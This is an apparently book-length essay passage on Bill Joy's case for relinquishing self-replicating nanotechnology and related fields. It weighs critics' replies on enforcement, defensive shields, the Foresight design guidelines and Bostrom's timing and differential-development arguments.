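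Bostrom's basic timing model overstates the harm of a short delay. It sets everyone's chance of dying each year at 1 in 40, since the average person has 40 years left. But most people are young enough to live for decades, and only about 1 in 130 dies in a given year. When the initial risk is low, waiting a year is worthwhile under his formula only if it reduces the risk by more than about 2.4 percentage points. Using the actual death rate lowers that threshold to about 0.7 points, close to the one in the earlier example.

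Bostrom observes that few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining years or killed them at once, though his simplest calculation treats this gamble as worthwhile. When he assumes that each extra year is worth a little less than the one before, the best delays become longer, but not dramatically.

People care about more than their own lifespans. Bostrom considers grandparents who would wait for the sake of their grandchildren, and replies that young people also love their grandparents, so the two effects may roughly cancel out. His reply does not address people who simply want humanity to continue. A reader of the online version of *Optimal timing for superintelligence* feared that people would quote its surgery comparison as a general argument for going faster. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Häggström reads the paper as a case for accelerating AI, which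 he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom writes that his analysis does not by itself support any policy. In a preface to the paper, he explains that he left out the effect on humanity's long-term future, which in 2003 he had thought decisive for anyone who gives moral weight to future people.

### Joy's answer, and who pays for restraint

Joy questioned whether people needed the benefits enough to take the risk. He argued that "there is a limit to our material needs", and that near-immortality is not the only ideal worth pursuing. The French writer Jacques Attali describes four successive utopias: eternity, liberty, equality and fraternity. Joy preferred fraternity, in which people find happiness in the happiness of others. He also cited the Dalai Lama's view that neither material progress nor the power of knowledge is the key to happiness, and hoped people could find outlets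 for their creativity other than endless economic growth.

This is a poor answer to someone with cancer, as Kurzweil pointed out, though it is a reasonable one to someone who wants a faster computer or a cheaper car. He added that two centuries ago almost everyone lived a short, poor and precarious life, and that many people still do. Joy accepted part of this, recalling that medical advances had helped his diabetic grandfather.

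More called ageing and death the "serial extinction of humanity". He thought people in the future would be horrified that crowds had protested against genetically modified crops but never for research on ageing. "Extinction" is the wrong word, because children replace the dead and humanity survives. But his complaint is reasonable if only people alive today count, since they will all die without such research.

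Bostrom's 2026 paper makes the point about fairness more carefully. Old and sick people have less time to wait and people with miserable lives have less to lose, so a society that gives extra weight to the worst off should accept more risk to get the benefits sooner. But this assumes that the worst off would receive the benefits. Many of the world's poorest people die of illnesses that clean water and existing drugs could prevent, so a new invention would not necessarily save them. They would also die in an extinction if somebody else took the risk and it went wrong.

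Kurzweil argued that people already accept a similar bargain with computers. He estimated that the damage from viruses and other self-copying programs is much less than one-tenth of 1 per cent of the benefit people get from computers and networks. That is a good reason to keep using computers. But people who lose their files can still benefit from computers afterwards, whereas extinction would end the benefits of a technology, however large they had been.

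### Could the technology prevent other extinctions?

A machine that might kill everyone could also protect people from other extinction risks. Medical robots could fight an engineered plague, and cheap spacecraft could deflect an asteroid or carry settlers to other planets, so that no single disaster on Earth would end the species. Bostrom makes the same argument for superintelligence, which he thinks could help prevent wars and counter new biological weapons.

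Protection against natural disasters would justify very little risk. Toby Ord estimated the total existential risk from natural causes at about one in 10,000 over the next century. A technology with a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone would add about a hundred times as much risk as it could remove by preventing all natural existential disasters in that period.

Human-made dangers provide a better argument for molecular manufacturing. If it could halve the risk from engineered pandemics, which Ord estimates at one in 30, it would reduce the chance of catastrophe by about 1.7 percentage points, more than offsetting a 1 per cent risk of its own. But it might also make wars more likely, as Gubrud and Treder argued.

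Settling space might not prevent extinction. Joy asked who would take responsibility for the people left behind, and suspected that the settlers would take their problems with them. Replicators that can cross space could follow the settlers. The settlers would be safer from a disaster confined to Earth, such as a plague, but only once their settlement could survive without supplies from Earth.

These protections are a stronger argument against a permanent ban than against a short delay. If Ord's pandemic risk is spread evenly over the century, halving it would reduce risk by less than 0.02 percentage points a year. A one-year delay that cut the risk from molecular manufacturing by half a percentage point would therefore still lower the total risk, while a hundred-year ban would forgo the full 1.7-point reduction in pandemic risk.

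Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) turns the same trade-off into a rule for when to stop waiting. Under this rule, people should keep delaying as long as another year of safety work would reduce the risk from the new technology by more than the risk they face from other dangers that year. Delay is therefore not worthwhile if nobody uses it to make the technology safer.

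## The argument for relinquishment and the objections to it

Joy proposed relinquishing these technologies, not just delaying them. Relinquishment means choosing not to develop a technology, or not to pursue the knowledge behind it, because people judge it too dangerous. Several of his critics also feared self-replicating machines, and disagreed with him mainly about whether a ban could work and what would happen to the people who obeyed it.

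### Joy's argument

Joy did not number his premises, but his case is an argument by elimination:

1. Genetics, nanotechnology and robotics could cause human extinction, by accident or through misuse.
2. People cannot escape the danger by moving into space.
3. Defensive shields would come too late or would be as dangerous as the weapons.
4. People can agree to limit these technologies and "certain kinds of knowledge" behind them, and can check that everyone complies.
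5. Relinquishment is therefore the only realistic course.

Joy thought people should act before anybody had seen a dangerous machine. The final step in building the atomic bomb was large and difficult, but he thought self-replication in the wild might arrive as suddenly as the cloning of a mammal. A ban could then be too late, because people can copy ideas freely but have to mine and refine uranium.

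Some people had suggested colonizing the galaxy with self-replicating probes. Joy calculated that if Kurzweil and Moravec were right about the pace of technology, people might have to leave Earth by the middle of this century, and most would be left behind. His main critics did not rely on escaping Earth either.

Drexler had proposed defending against dangerous replicators with an active shield, a standing force of machines that would detect and destroy them. Joy objected that the shield might attack the biosphere it was supposed to protect, as an immune system sometimes attacks the body. He also cited the science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke on President Reagan's plan to shield the United States from nuclear missiles. Clarke thought that a total defence might be possible in a century or so, but that the same research would produce weapons far worse than missiles. Joy argued more generally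 in his interview with Walker that defenders have to stop every virus, including ones they have never seen, while an attacker needs only one to get through.

Joy argued for relinquishment by eliminating the alternatives. Such an argument fails if it leaves out a good option, or if the remaining option is no better than the rejected ones. Joy dismissed some of Drexler's safeguards as naive, but he did not discuss one that Drexler had long recommended, which was to design machines that stop working without a rare ingredient. He rejected escape and shields as "undesirable or unachievable or both", and his critics thought the same of relinquishment.

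### Inspectors, oaths and whistleblowers

Joy modeled relinquishment on the treaties that ban biological and chemical weapons. He thought inspection would be difficult but possible, and that a ban becomes harder to verify as forbidden work becomes harder to distinguish from legitimate work. Nuclear technology was a fairly easy case in 1945 because its civilian and military uses were reasonably separate and a bomb test released radioactivity that other countries could measure.

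Joy's three technologies have neither advantage, and companies develop them for sale. Inspectors would therefore have to visit businesses on an unprecedented scale and search computer files as well as buildings. Companies would have to show inspectors their trade secrets, so Joy suggested new legal protection for intellectual property. He expected strong resistance to the loss of privacy and freedom.

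He also wanted scientists and engineers to adopt a code of conduct like the Hippocratic oath, and to report violations even if they would suffer greatly for it. Hans Bethe, a physicist who had worked on the atomic bomb, had already called on all scientists to stop working on weapons of mass destruction.

In a later article for *The Washington Post*, Joy turned these ideas into a programme of five steps, which Freeman Dyson quotes in The New York Review of Books:

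1. Scientists, technologists and corporate leaders vow not to work on weapons of mass destruction.
2. An international body examines the dangers of new technology in public.
3. Stricter liability makes companies responsible for the harm they cause, and they insure themselves against it.
4. International authorities control knowledge and technologies that are too dangerous to sell.
5. People relinquish those so dangerous that nobody should ever have them.

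The insurance proposal is hard to reconcile with a footnote in Joy's original essay. The footnote cites David Forrest's argument that under strict liability nobody should, in theory, develop nanotechnology, because no developer could pay for destroying the biosphere. No insurer could pay out after human extinction either, though one could cover a smaller accident, such as one that poisoned a town.

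Joy told Walker that he worried less about a "James Bond megalomaniac" than about a normal business venture with a disastrous result that nobody had foreseen. The oath not to make weapons would not stop that company's scientists, because they would not think they were making any.

Whistleblowing works better against large projects than small ones. Suppose each person in a secret project has a 1 per cent chance of reporting it in any given year, independently of the others. Over five years, the chance that somebody reports a project of 100 people is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 99 per cent. For a team of five it is 1 − 0.99²⁵, or about 22 per cent. The first figure may be too high, since fear and loyalty can keep an entire organization quiet. The Soviet Union ran a large biological weapons programme for almost two decades after signing the treaty banning such weapons.

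### Would society let it happen?

John Seely Brown, then chief scientist of Xerox, and Paul Duguid, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, thought Joy had exaggerated the danger. In *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists*, Brown and Duguid (2000) accused him of "tunnel vision" for looking only at what technologies could do and ignoring the protesters, regulators, courts and customers who influence how people use them.

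Brown and Duguid (2001), in *Don't Count Society Out*, use nuclear power as their main example. They recall that in 1940 the physicist R. M. Langer predicted that families would run their homes and cars on uranium. As late as 1974, experts expected the United States to have some 4,000 nuclear power plants by the end of the century, but it had only about 100. Technical problems, protests, regulation and the interests of coal and gas producers had slowed construction.

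Genetically modified crops met resistance much faster. Aventis earned less than $1 million from licensing StarLink, a modified maize, and then faced costs of hundreds of millions of dollars when the maize turned up in other crops.

Brown and Duguid also complained that futurists count "1, 2, 3 … a million", as if every step after the first were easy. A replicator depends on its surroundings, which people can change, as they do when they build sewers or disconnect an infected computer. Researchers in competing laboratories also watch one another closely, which makes an accidental release easier to trace.

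Brown and Duguid thought that exaggerating a threat could itself do harm. Thomas Malthus argued at the end of the eighteenth century that population grows geometrically while food production grows only arithmetically. By his reasoning, there would be 256 times as many people by 2000 but only nine times as much food. The population in fact grew about sixfold, and food production kept up. Meanwhile, his argument helped justify harsh laws against the poor. Brown and Duguid feared that people who overestimated the danger from new technology might come to see civil liberties as a luxury.

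They still credited Joy with raising the alarm. They argued that people respond to warnings like those of Malthus and H. G. Wells, which helps to prevent the predicted disasters, and that Joy's own warning was one of the checks on technology that he could not find.

Their examples show that companies often fail to sell a technology that the public distrusts. But military laboratories don't need customers, and several countries acquired nuclear weapons during the decades in which nuclear power stalled. The accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl turned many people against nuclear power. Public opposition of this kind can help prevent extinction only if a smaller accident comes first, because nobody would survive an extinction-level accident to respond to it.

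Their reassurance about machines is also out of date, because AI systems now converse fluently. They wrote that computers were almost as far as ever from the language skills of a five-year-old, and that robots would not threaten society until they could do things like take a class or pass a law.

Brown and Duguid's evidence about nuclear power also challenges any of Joy's other critics who believe that only a police state can stop a profitable technology.

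### Would a ban disarm the defenders?

Freitas and Merkle argued that relinquishment would make the world more dangerous. They believed that attempts to block the research would fail, and would slow responsible groups more than irresponsible ones. People who had obeyed the ban would then have no defence when somebody eventually released a dangerous replicator. Max More made the same argument in his essay for Extropy Institute, calling unilateral relinquishment "unilateral disarmament". He wanted open societies to develop the technologies faster.

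Merkle had made a related point to Joy at a Stanford University symposium on 1 April 2000. According to an attendee's account, Slashdot's *Summary Of Symposium On Spiritual Machines*, Merkle said that nobody yet knew whether nanotechnology would favour attackers or defenders, and that people should do the research to find out rather than give it up. Joy later embarrassed him by asking which side biological weapons favour.

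Merkle was right that Joy had assumed the answer, but researchers might learn how to make the weapon before they learned whether anyone could stop it. Freitas's proposal reduces this problem by banning experiments with foraging machines while allowing software simulations of them. But simulation has limits, and chemists in Ottawa still had to find out by experiment which of two bonds would break when they pulled on a single molecule.

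Kurzweil drew encouragement from the response to computer viruses. People once feared that viruses would destroy computer networks, but antivirus software and other defences have largely contained them. Kurzweil answered the objection that computer viruses do not kill anyone by arguing that this strengthens his case. Because viruses are rarely deadly, he said, more people release them and the authorities respond less urgently, whereas a deadly replicator would provoke a far more intense response. That may be true, but an intense response takes time to organize, and programmers had thousands of survivable outbreaks from which to learn how to defend computers.

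Freitas and Merkle support their case with a historical example from the law professor Glenn Reynolds. In 1875 Britain banned private experiments with explosives and rockets, and Reynolds says that as a result German missiles fell on London "rather than the other way around". This is weak evidence, because nearly seventy years separate the law from the missiles, and the British government remained free to fund its own rockets, as the German army did.

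Joy thought a shield against replicators could be as dangerous as the replicators themselves. Freitas and Merkle quote his response in 2000, in which he called such a shield "so outlandishly dangerous that I can't imagine we would attempt to deploy it".

Whether a ban would disarm defenders depends on how much it covers. Freitas and Merkle concede that a fully effective ban might avoid the danger, but they do not think anybody could enforce one on every group for ever. If some groups evaded a ban on all molecular manufacturing, law-abiding countries would lack the tools for defence. A ban on free-range replicators alone would weaken defenders very little, because the robots Freitas proposed for removing replicators from the air do not copy themselves.

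### Would everyone agree to stop?

More thought it "incredibly obvious" that the world's six billion people would never agree to give up technologies with such large medical and military benefits. Governments had failed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, which are terrifying and relatively easy to detect. He thought relinquishment was a utopian fantasy unless it was imposed by force, in which case it would be a "frightening dystopia".

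Kurzweil argued that relinquishment would take a great deal of force because nanotechnology results from a trend towards smaller parts that runs through all of technology. A government could not close a single programme to stop it, because "myriad projects with diverse goals" contribute to it. A company or country that gave it up would lose to its competitors, which he called "economic suicide". At a discussion at Carnegie Mellon University, he said that preventing the catastrophe Joy feared would basically mean stopping all technological development. This would probably require militaristic state control, according to extracts from a *Pittsburgh Post-Gazette* report that the Foresight Institute published. Joy said at the same event that society needed to limit the information individuals can access.

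Kurzweil's argument works well against a ban on everything called nanotechnology. Chip designers and chemists who make drug particles both work at the nanoscale, and neither are building machines that copy themselves. But a ban on only mechanosynthesis, the machine-guided chemistry that assemblers would need, would require monitoring far fewer people, because very few laboratories do it in 2026. There could be too many people to monitor if nanofactories worked and millions of people owned one.

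Joy had a good reason to want an early ban, since enforcing one would require much less intrusion before the technology spread. But that is also when supporters have the least evidence that the machines are dangerous, or even possible.

Kurzweil also warned that a broad ban would drive research underground, where terrorists and other irresponsible people would have "a monopoly on deadly expertise". Reynolds agreed, writing in an article that the Foresight Institute excerpted that people could do such research secretly, on small budgets and in buildings that are hard to spot.

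A secret group would still need the billions of dollars that Gubrud expected the first assemblers to cost. Hiding from inspectors would also make it harder to hire specialists, buy unusual equipment or learn from published results. The warning is much more convincing for biology, where Kurzweil expected ordinary college laboratories to be able to create dangerous germs.

### The freedom to inquire

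Joy knew that he was asking people to restrict the pursuit of knowledge, which they value. He quoted Aristotle's statement that all people by nature desire to know, but argued that if the unlimited pursuit of knowledge puts everyone in danger of extinction, it is common sense to re-examine it.

The physicist Freeman Dyson debated relinquishment with Joy in January 2001 at the World Economic Forum in Davos. Joy was already taking an extreme position in favour of precaution, so the organizers asked Dyson to take an extreme one in favour of liberty to make the debate interesting. Dyson published his side two years later in "The Future Needs Us!", a review of Michael Crichton's novel *Prey*, in which a company loses control of a swarm of tiny robots. He agreed that the dangers were real but opposed Joy's proposals to control and relinquish knowledge, which he considered censorship of scientific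 inquiry.

Dyson compared the dispute to one in 1644, when the poet John Milton urged the English Parliament to let people print books without a licence. Parliament had serious grounds for fear, because Europe was in the middle of religious wars and a book could help to start the killing. Milton accepted that authorities might punish a dangerous book, but only "thereafter", once it had done harm. He added that people learn virtue and vice from the same material, so a censor cannot remove one without the other. Dyson thought Milton's advice might still be useful if readers replaced the word "book" with "experiment".

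Milton's rule works only if somebody survives to do the punishing. The religious wars devastated Germany, but the survivors could rebuild and hold people responsible, which nobody could do after human extinction.

Dyson did not always insist on waiting for harm. He praised the biologists who paused gene-splicing experiments in the 1970s and then forbade the most dangerous ones before anyone had been hurt. He accepted these rules, which the biologists had agreed on voluntarily, but objected to control by governments or international authorities. Voluntary rules leave Joy's hardest problem unsolved because they do not bind people who refuse to join.

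Dyson's objection is strongest against bans on knowledge. A law against building a foraging replicator would still let chemists study the reactions such a machine would use and publish their findings, but banning publication of those reactions would also hinder people designing medicines or defences. This distinction would matter less if nanofactories became common, because anyone with a complete design could then build the machine.

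More went further than Dyson, writing that even if relinquishment improved humanity's chance of survival, it might not be the most ethical choice, because "mere survival" is not enough. He also accused Joy of misreading Friedrich Nietzsche. Joy had quoted Nietzsche's remark that the pursuit of truth at any price constantly proves dangerous, and More replied that Nietzsche liked the danger. More is probably right about Nietzsche. But people must survive to have a life of challenge and discovery, and someone who risks everyone's life does so without their consent.

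### Giving up only the most dangerous machines

Kurzweil accepted part of Joy's remedy. He supported "fine-grained" relinquishment, his term for giving up specific dangerous capabilities, such as free-range replication, while developing the rest of the field. He wrote that he and Joy agreed that technology should progress and disagreed only about how much of it to give up.

| | A ban on the whole field | A ban on the most dangerous part |
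|---|---|---|
| Joy | Unclear | Yes |
| Kurzweil | No | Yes, with professional guidelines and regulation |
| More | No | Possibly, if it is voluntary and a safer method exists |
| Freitas and Merkle | No | Yes, by moratorium or law |
| Phoenix and Drexler | No | Yes, by prohibition |
| Dyson | No | Yes, if scientists agree to it themselves |

Joy's position is unclear because his wording varies. He wrote of relinquishing "certain" technologies within the three fields, which could mean very few, but he also argued that the fields as a whole were too powerful to defend against. His critics mostly attacked the broader reading. The fifth step of his later programme covers only technologies so dangerous that nobody should ever have them, which is close to what Kurzweil supported.

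The agreement is easiest to put into practice for molecular machines. Kurzweil endorsed a Foresight Institute guideline against building machines that can replicate in a natural environment. He also suggested banning machines that carry their own replication instructions, so that any replicating machine would have to receive its instructions from a secure central computer. Phoenix and Drexler would prohibit "anything resembling a dangerous self-replicating nanomachine".

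A self-copying machine that ate oil spills would be one borderline case, because it could not live in a forest but might spread through oilfields and pipelines. The word "resembling" would let regulators ban such a machine before it could live anywhere. Freitas suggests restricting several abilities at once, including how independently a machine can act, what it can consume, whether it can move and whether its design can change. A machine that lacked all of these abilities would not become a free-range replicator through one mistake or one dishonest alteration.

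Neither of Kurzweil's rules would work for genetics. Bacteria already replicate in natural environments and carry their own instructions, so applying the rules strictly would forbid nearly all genetic engineering of microbes. Kurzweil acknowledged that biologists cannot make living things depend on a central computer for their instructions. Freitas exempted purely biological experiments from his moratorium because researchers already followed other guidelines for them. Genetic engineering, the part of Joy's warning that was closest to being practical, therefore needs different rules. So does the robot economy that Moravec described, because factory robots could take over production without being able to live in the wild.

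Freitas and Merkle argue that governments already regulate most technologies according to how dangerous each version is. Anyone can buy a highway flare, professionals need a licence for large fireworks, and international treaties restrict nuclear explosives. This is a sensible way to write the rules, but enforcing them would be harder than the comparison suggests. Society survives even though many people take banned drugs, but it might not survive a single violation of a ban on free-range replicators. Freitas and Merkle recognize that some people would break the law, so they also want monitoring and defences.

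A narrow ban is also harder to enforce in one respect. If all molecular manufacturing were illegal, finding a nanofactory would be enough to prove a violation, whereas if only foraging replicators were illegal, many nanofactories would be lawful and inspectors would have to work out what each one was making. By Joy's own rule, that makes violations harder to verify. But far fewer people would have a reason to break a narrow ban, and most manufacturers would want the inspectors to succeed.

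Kurzweil's alternative would also take away some of people's privacy, so he and Joy both had to decide how much privacy to give up. Kurzweil wanted the police to use computer-assisted surveillance, and noted that intelligence agencies were already scanning telephone calls for particular words.

### If somebody will build it anyway

People who call a technology inevitable may mean only that somebody will build it eventually. They may also mean that delaying it is pointless, but this does not follow. Treating cancer is worthwhile even though everyone who recovers will still die eventually.

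The claim that somebody will build these machines is stronger for some machines than for others. Kurzweil argues that technology advances through many small projects, each worth doing for its own sake. This could well lead to nanofactories, if they can work, because companies would want each improvement. It is a poor reason to expect a free-range replicator, such as a machine that can digest leaves, because improvements like smaller computer chips do not bring anyone much closer to building one. Phoenix and Drexler also thought that a free-range replicator would be very difficult to build and of little use to most people.

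Progress also depends on what people choose to pay for. NASA declined to fund the self-replicating lunar factory that its team had designed in 1980, and nobody else built one. In 2000, Kurzweil expected self-replicating nanomachines to be at least one decade away, and probably more than two. Twenty-six years later, researchers can place carbon atoms in pairs. This pace is consistent with his forecast but gives little support to the idea that nothing can slow the work.

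Over a long enough period, almost anything that remains possible becomes likely, but lowering the chance each year still delays it on average. If there is a 1 per cent chance each year that somebody builds a free-range replicator, the average wait is 100 years. Halving the chance doubles the wait to 200 years. Most people would care a great deal about the extra century, even though somebody almost certainly builds a replicator eventually in both cases.

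Joy told Walker that people could get wherever they wanted to go without rushing. He thought technology was changing about a thousand times faster than the culture and institutions people use to make collective decisions. A delay would give those institutions time to catch up, but only if people used it for that.

More's warning about irresponsible developers is a better objection to delay than inevitability is. Suppose that careful developers are L years ahead of careless ones and agree to slow down by d years. The careless developers will also lose some time, because they rely on the leaders' published results, suppliers and trained staff. If they lose a fraction s of the delay, the careful developers' new lead is

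L − (1 − s)d

If the leaders are five years ahead and the careless developers work entirely independently (s = 0), the careless developers overtake them if the leaders delay for more than five years. If the careless developers lose half as much time as the leaders, the leaders can delay for up to ten years. If they lose 80 per cent as much, the limit is 25 years.

More's conclusion that restraint disarms the responsible therefore depends on s being low. It may be fairly high for molecular machines. If costs fall as steeply for latecomers as Gubrud expected, that is probably because latecomers can use what the pioneers have learned. A rival government with its own large programme would depend much less on the pioneers, as would a biologist using equipment that thousands of laboratories already own. An agreement that included the rivals would slow them too, which is why Joy wanted international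 inspection.

### What Joy did next

Joy had first raised these concerns in a brief talk to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences in October 1999, later published in the academy's bulletin as *Technology and Humanity Reach A Crossroads* (Joy, 2000). In the *Wired* essay, an expanded version of the talk, he suggested that the academy take up the subject with the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists discuss arms control. He complained that the conferences had started about 15 years too late to prevent the nuclear arms race.

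He was still working on making software more reliable. He wrote that he would be morally obliged to stop if he came to believe that this work made the world more dangerous, and that he could imagine reaching that conclusion.

In his interview with Walker, Joy said it would be "very rational" for a political movement to constrain all technological development. He rejected the old argument that pure scientists need not think about politics, saying that universities now worked closely with companies and most research had a commercial purpose. But he admitted that no existing institution could make such decisions, and said people would have to create new ones.

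By late 2003 his emphasis had changed. Freitas and Merkle quote a December interview in *Wired*, "Hope Is a Lousy Defense", in which he said that the technologies "won't stop themselves", so people needed to "do whatever we can to give the good guys a head start".

Freitas and Merkle treat this as a concession, and it largely is. Responsible developers can get a head start only by working on the technology, as More and Merkle told Joy in 2000. But keeping that head start would still require somebody to slow everyone else down, probably with many of the inspections Joy had proposed.

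## Alternatives to relinquishment: defences, design rules and the order of invention

Joy's remark about giving the good guys a head start does not specify how they should use it. Drexler wanted them to build a defence before anyone released a dangerous replicator. The Foresight Institute wanted engineers to design machines that could not replicate uncontrollably. Bostrom wanted people to develop protective technologies before dangerous ones. These policies are compatible, and most of Joy's critics favoured some mixture of them.

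### Drexler's active shield

In *Engines of Creation*, Drexler proposed tiny machines that would act somewhat like white blood cells, attacking dangerous replicators of every kind. He called this defence an active shield to distinguish it from a fixed wall. Its designers would have to plan for intelligent enemies as well as accidents. He suggested that they run both sides of a small-scale arms race in the laboratory until they found a defence that reliably won.

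Kurzweil also wanted "immune" responses tailored to each technology, and he was encouraged by the success of antivirus software. But Freitas and Merkle quote a journalist who found that some leading virus writers email each new virus to antivirus companies as soon as they finish it, so the companies can study it and send a remedy to millions of computers. Defenders against replicators could not count on such help, and a new replicator might double many times while they studied it.

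Freitas did not ask anyone to build a shield immediately. His paper ends with three main recommendations:

1. An immediate international moratorium on experiments with foraging replicators made of non-biological hardware. Biological experiments and software simulations could continue.
2. Continuous infrared surveillance of the Earth's surface from geostationary satellites, to keep an inventory of living matter and find any fast-growing hot spots.
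3. A long-term research programme on defence. Researchers would simulate attacks and countermeasures, design global monitoring systems, look for ways to tell friendly robots from hostile ones, and eventually design defensive robots.

He also recommended long-term surveillance within the environment itself. This might include sampling land, sea and air for replicators, and would expand as molecular technology developed. Only the satellites could start with existing technology, perhaps as an extension of those NASA uses to study the climate.

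### Could defenders keep up?

Freitas thinks defenders would have three advantages while hostile replicators were multiplying. They could make and position their robots in advance. Those robots could concentrate on attacking, whereas the replicators would have to copy themselves and hide. Destroying a complex machine also usually takes fewer resources than building one. He thinks only the advantage of preparation would remain fully effective once the replicators stopped copying themselves and began to destroy living things.

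He also gives a condition for stopping a population of replicators from growing:

mass of defenders ≥ (T ÷ τ) × mass of replicators

Here T is the time a defender takes to find and disable one replicator, and τ is the time a replicator takes to copy itself. If T is 100 seconds and τ is 1,000 seconds, the defenders need to weigh only a tenth as much as the replicators.

Freitas expects T to be much shorter than τ in most cases, but T includes search time. He allows 100 seconds for a robot to inspect one cell, as long as his fastest practical replicator takes to copy itself. A robot that had to inspect ten cells to find each replicator would need 1,000 seconds, so the defenders would have to outweigh the replicators ten to one. To avoid this, a robot that found one replicator would have to be able to summon others to the same place.

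Delay matters even more. If replicators double every 100 seconds, defenders who arrive ten minutes late need 64 times as many robots, and those who arrive an hour late need about 70 billion times as many. If the replicators double every 20 minutes, as fast-growing bacteria do, an hour's delay means defenders need only eight times as many. A defence that waits for orders is therefore at a huge disadvantage against replicators that double every few minutes.

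Replicators have much less of an advantage over defensive robots already in place. Freitas calculates that his proposed fleet of 10²¹ robots would detect a milligram of replicators in a 30-metre redwood within about a tenth of a second. A milligram is roughly 120 million replicators of the size he assumes, but on his figures the tree would contain about 40 billion defenders, or more than 300 for each replicator. The whole fleet would use about 0.1 per cent as much power as humanity. Finney's objection still applies, because people would have to survive long enough to build the fleet.

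Better detectors could also give people more warning. Freitas notes that chip factories already measure dust at about ten particles per cubic metre. If similar monitors could pick out replicators, they might detect grey dust at a hundred-millionth of the mass that would block the Sun. That would increase the warning from three and a half hours to about 14 hours, which is still less than the day his proposed net would need to sweep the atmosphere. He suggests that a net with 10,000 times as much material could do it in about 15 minutes, but people would have to build it beforehand.

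Freitas and Merkle expect people to develop an emergency service for molecular machines, like the one for fires, which uses kitchen extinguishers, sprinklers, fire engines and aircraft. They predict that it will be "equally effective". That is optimistic, because firefighters have learned from thousands of years of fires that destroyed a building or a city, whereas an accident with self-replicating machines might leave no one to learn from it.

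### Could the shield become the danger?

Joy feared that an active shield might attack the biosphere. In *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development*, Jacobstein (2006) accepts that skilled attackers could reprogram such a defence to turn on itself, but replies that the body's immune system is useful despite its failures and that designers could add several layers of security. A novelist writing for Nanotechnology Now (2004) called active shields "seemingly suicidal", but admitted that his own alternative, a "superswarm", was also insane in its own way.

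Freitas gives Joy's objection less weight than his own figures support. He imagines about 100 billion robots circulating in each person and inspecting every cell daily. He estimates that they would fill a tenth of a cubic centimetre, so they would weigh about 0.2 grams. His formula for malicious replicators implies that 0.15 grams could kill a person in a day. The protective robots might lack the equipment to drill through tissue, but they would have to enter cells and disable other machines. Anyone who took control of them would have a potential weapon inside every human body.

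Random mistakes by the robots would do far less harm than a mistake they all shared. The worldwide fleet would inspect about 10¹⁹ cells a second. If it wrongly destroyed one healthy cell in every trillion inspected, the world would lose about ten million cells a second, roughly as many as three human bodies replace in that time. But if all the robots mistook a protein in wheat for part of a replicator, they would attack wheat everywhere at once.

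Designers could reduce this danger by building monitors that report replicators but cannot destroy them. The response would be slower, because the devices that destroy replicators would have to come from somewhere else. Joy's objection does not apply to Freitas's satellites, which cannot attack anything.

### The Foresight guidelines

The Foresight Institute tried to reduce the need for a defensive shield by writing design rules for engineers. In February 1999, Drexler, Merkle, Reynolds and nine others drafted the first version at a workshop in Monterey, California. They were still debating whether it was ready to publish when Joy's essay came out. Joy suggested improvements in May 2000, including requiring developers to buy insurance. The institute published version 3.7 that June.

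The main rule is that no artificial replicator should be able to copy itself in a natural environment. If a worker accidentally washes an assembler down a drain, for example, it should not be able to replicate there. The guidelines include several technical safeguards to enforce this rule, and Reynolds adds a limit on the number of generations.

| Safeguard | What would stop a runaway | How it could fail |
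|---|---|---|
| Artificial fuel or "vitamin" | The assembler runs out of something that does not exist in nature | The substance turns up in industrial waste |
| Broadcast instructions | It no longer receives the signal it needs to make a copy | Somebody else transmits the signal |
| Encrypted blueprint | Copying errors ruin the blueprint, so its descendants cannot evolve around the other safeguards | It makes perfect copies, which encryption does not prevent |
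| Control signals routed through the whole machine | A part that breaks off cannot work alone | The whole machine escapes |
| Termination date | The assembler and its copies shut down on a set day | A clock breaks |
| Generation limit | Its descendants stop copying after a set number of generations | A counter breaks |

The vitamin supply limits how many copies the machines can make, however fast they make them. A spilled gram of assemblers, each carrying enough of the vitamin for ten copies, could make at most ten more grams. A limit of ten generations would let one assembler become at most 1,024.

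Encryption works differently, because it only makes faulty copies fail. Suppose one copy in ten contains an error. Without encryption, a machine at the end of a chain of 100 copies could carry about ten changes, whereas with it the machine would match the original. Encryption therefore stops the machines from evolving a way to function without the vitamin, but it does not stop a runaway by itself, because the population still grows by 90 per cent each generation.

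A termination date can fail even if the clocks are very reliable. If a billion machines have escaped and one in a million has a broken clock, 1,000 will survive the shutdown date. If their copies inherit the fault, there will be about a billion again after 20 doublings. The guidelines therefore combine safeguards. If one machine in a million could also work without the vitamin, and the two faults were independent, only one in a trillion would have both. But the faults would not be independent if one programming error caused both, or if somebody removed both safeguards on purpose.

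Freitas and Merkle think broadcast instructions alone would almost eliminate the chance of machines copying themselves outside a highly artificial setting. Kurzweil hopes biologists may one day use the same safeguard by replacing the DNA in living things with nanomachines that receive their instructions from outside.

After Phoenix and Drexler showed how a nanofactory might work without free-living assemblers, the institute went further in its 2004 version and recommended manufacturing systems that use no self-replicating machines. It also asked developers to score their own compliance with each rule from 0 to 5. This would help a careful company find its weaknesses, but full marks could also result from careless scoring.

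### Why the rules would not stop an attacker

Somebody who wants a runaway replicator can leave the safeguards out. Reynolds expects built-in protections to be effective against accidents but only "helpful (though not insuperable)" against abuse, which he regards as the real problem. He also considers restricting the riskiest molecular machines to licensed professionals, but he expects people to get around such limits, just as they get around controls on explosives by mixing fuel oil with fertilizer or through theft, bribery and blackmail.

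The safeguards could still slow down an attacker who stole a legal machine instead of designing one. Changing the machine's termination date might take only new software, but removing its need for a vitamin could require finding new chemical reactions and building new tools to perform them. Rules that require a physical dependency are therefore more useful against thieves than rules that depend on software.

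The institute also wants to offer cheaper insurance to companies that comply and to limit access to technology and markets for those that refuse. These incentives could influence a manufacturer, but they would not deter a terrorist who needs neither insurance nor customers.

The institute argued that a ban that was 99.99 per cent effective would leave the technology to the 0.01 per cent who ignored it. The same objection applies to its guidelines, because anyone willing to break a ban would be willing to break them too. But under guidelines, unlike a ban, everyone else could still develop defences. Jacobstein concedes that a sophisticated and determined adversary could get around most guidelines and built-in controls, so he also wants monitoring and an immune system. Joy's worry about shields therefore still applies to an approach based on design rules.

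### Changing the order of invention

In a 2002 paper on existential risks, Bostrom proposed differential technological development: speeding up protective technologies and slowing down dangerous ones. He thought it was probably impossible to stop the development of a technology with large commercial potential, but that people might still influence which technologies came first. He wanted defences against nanotechnology in place before many independent powers could build weapons with it.

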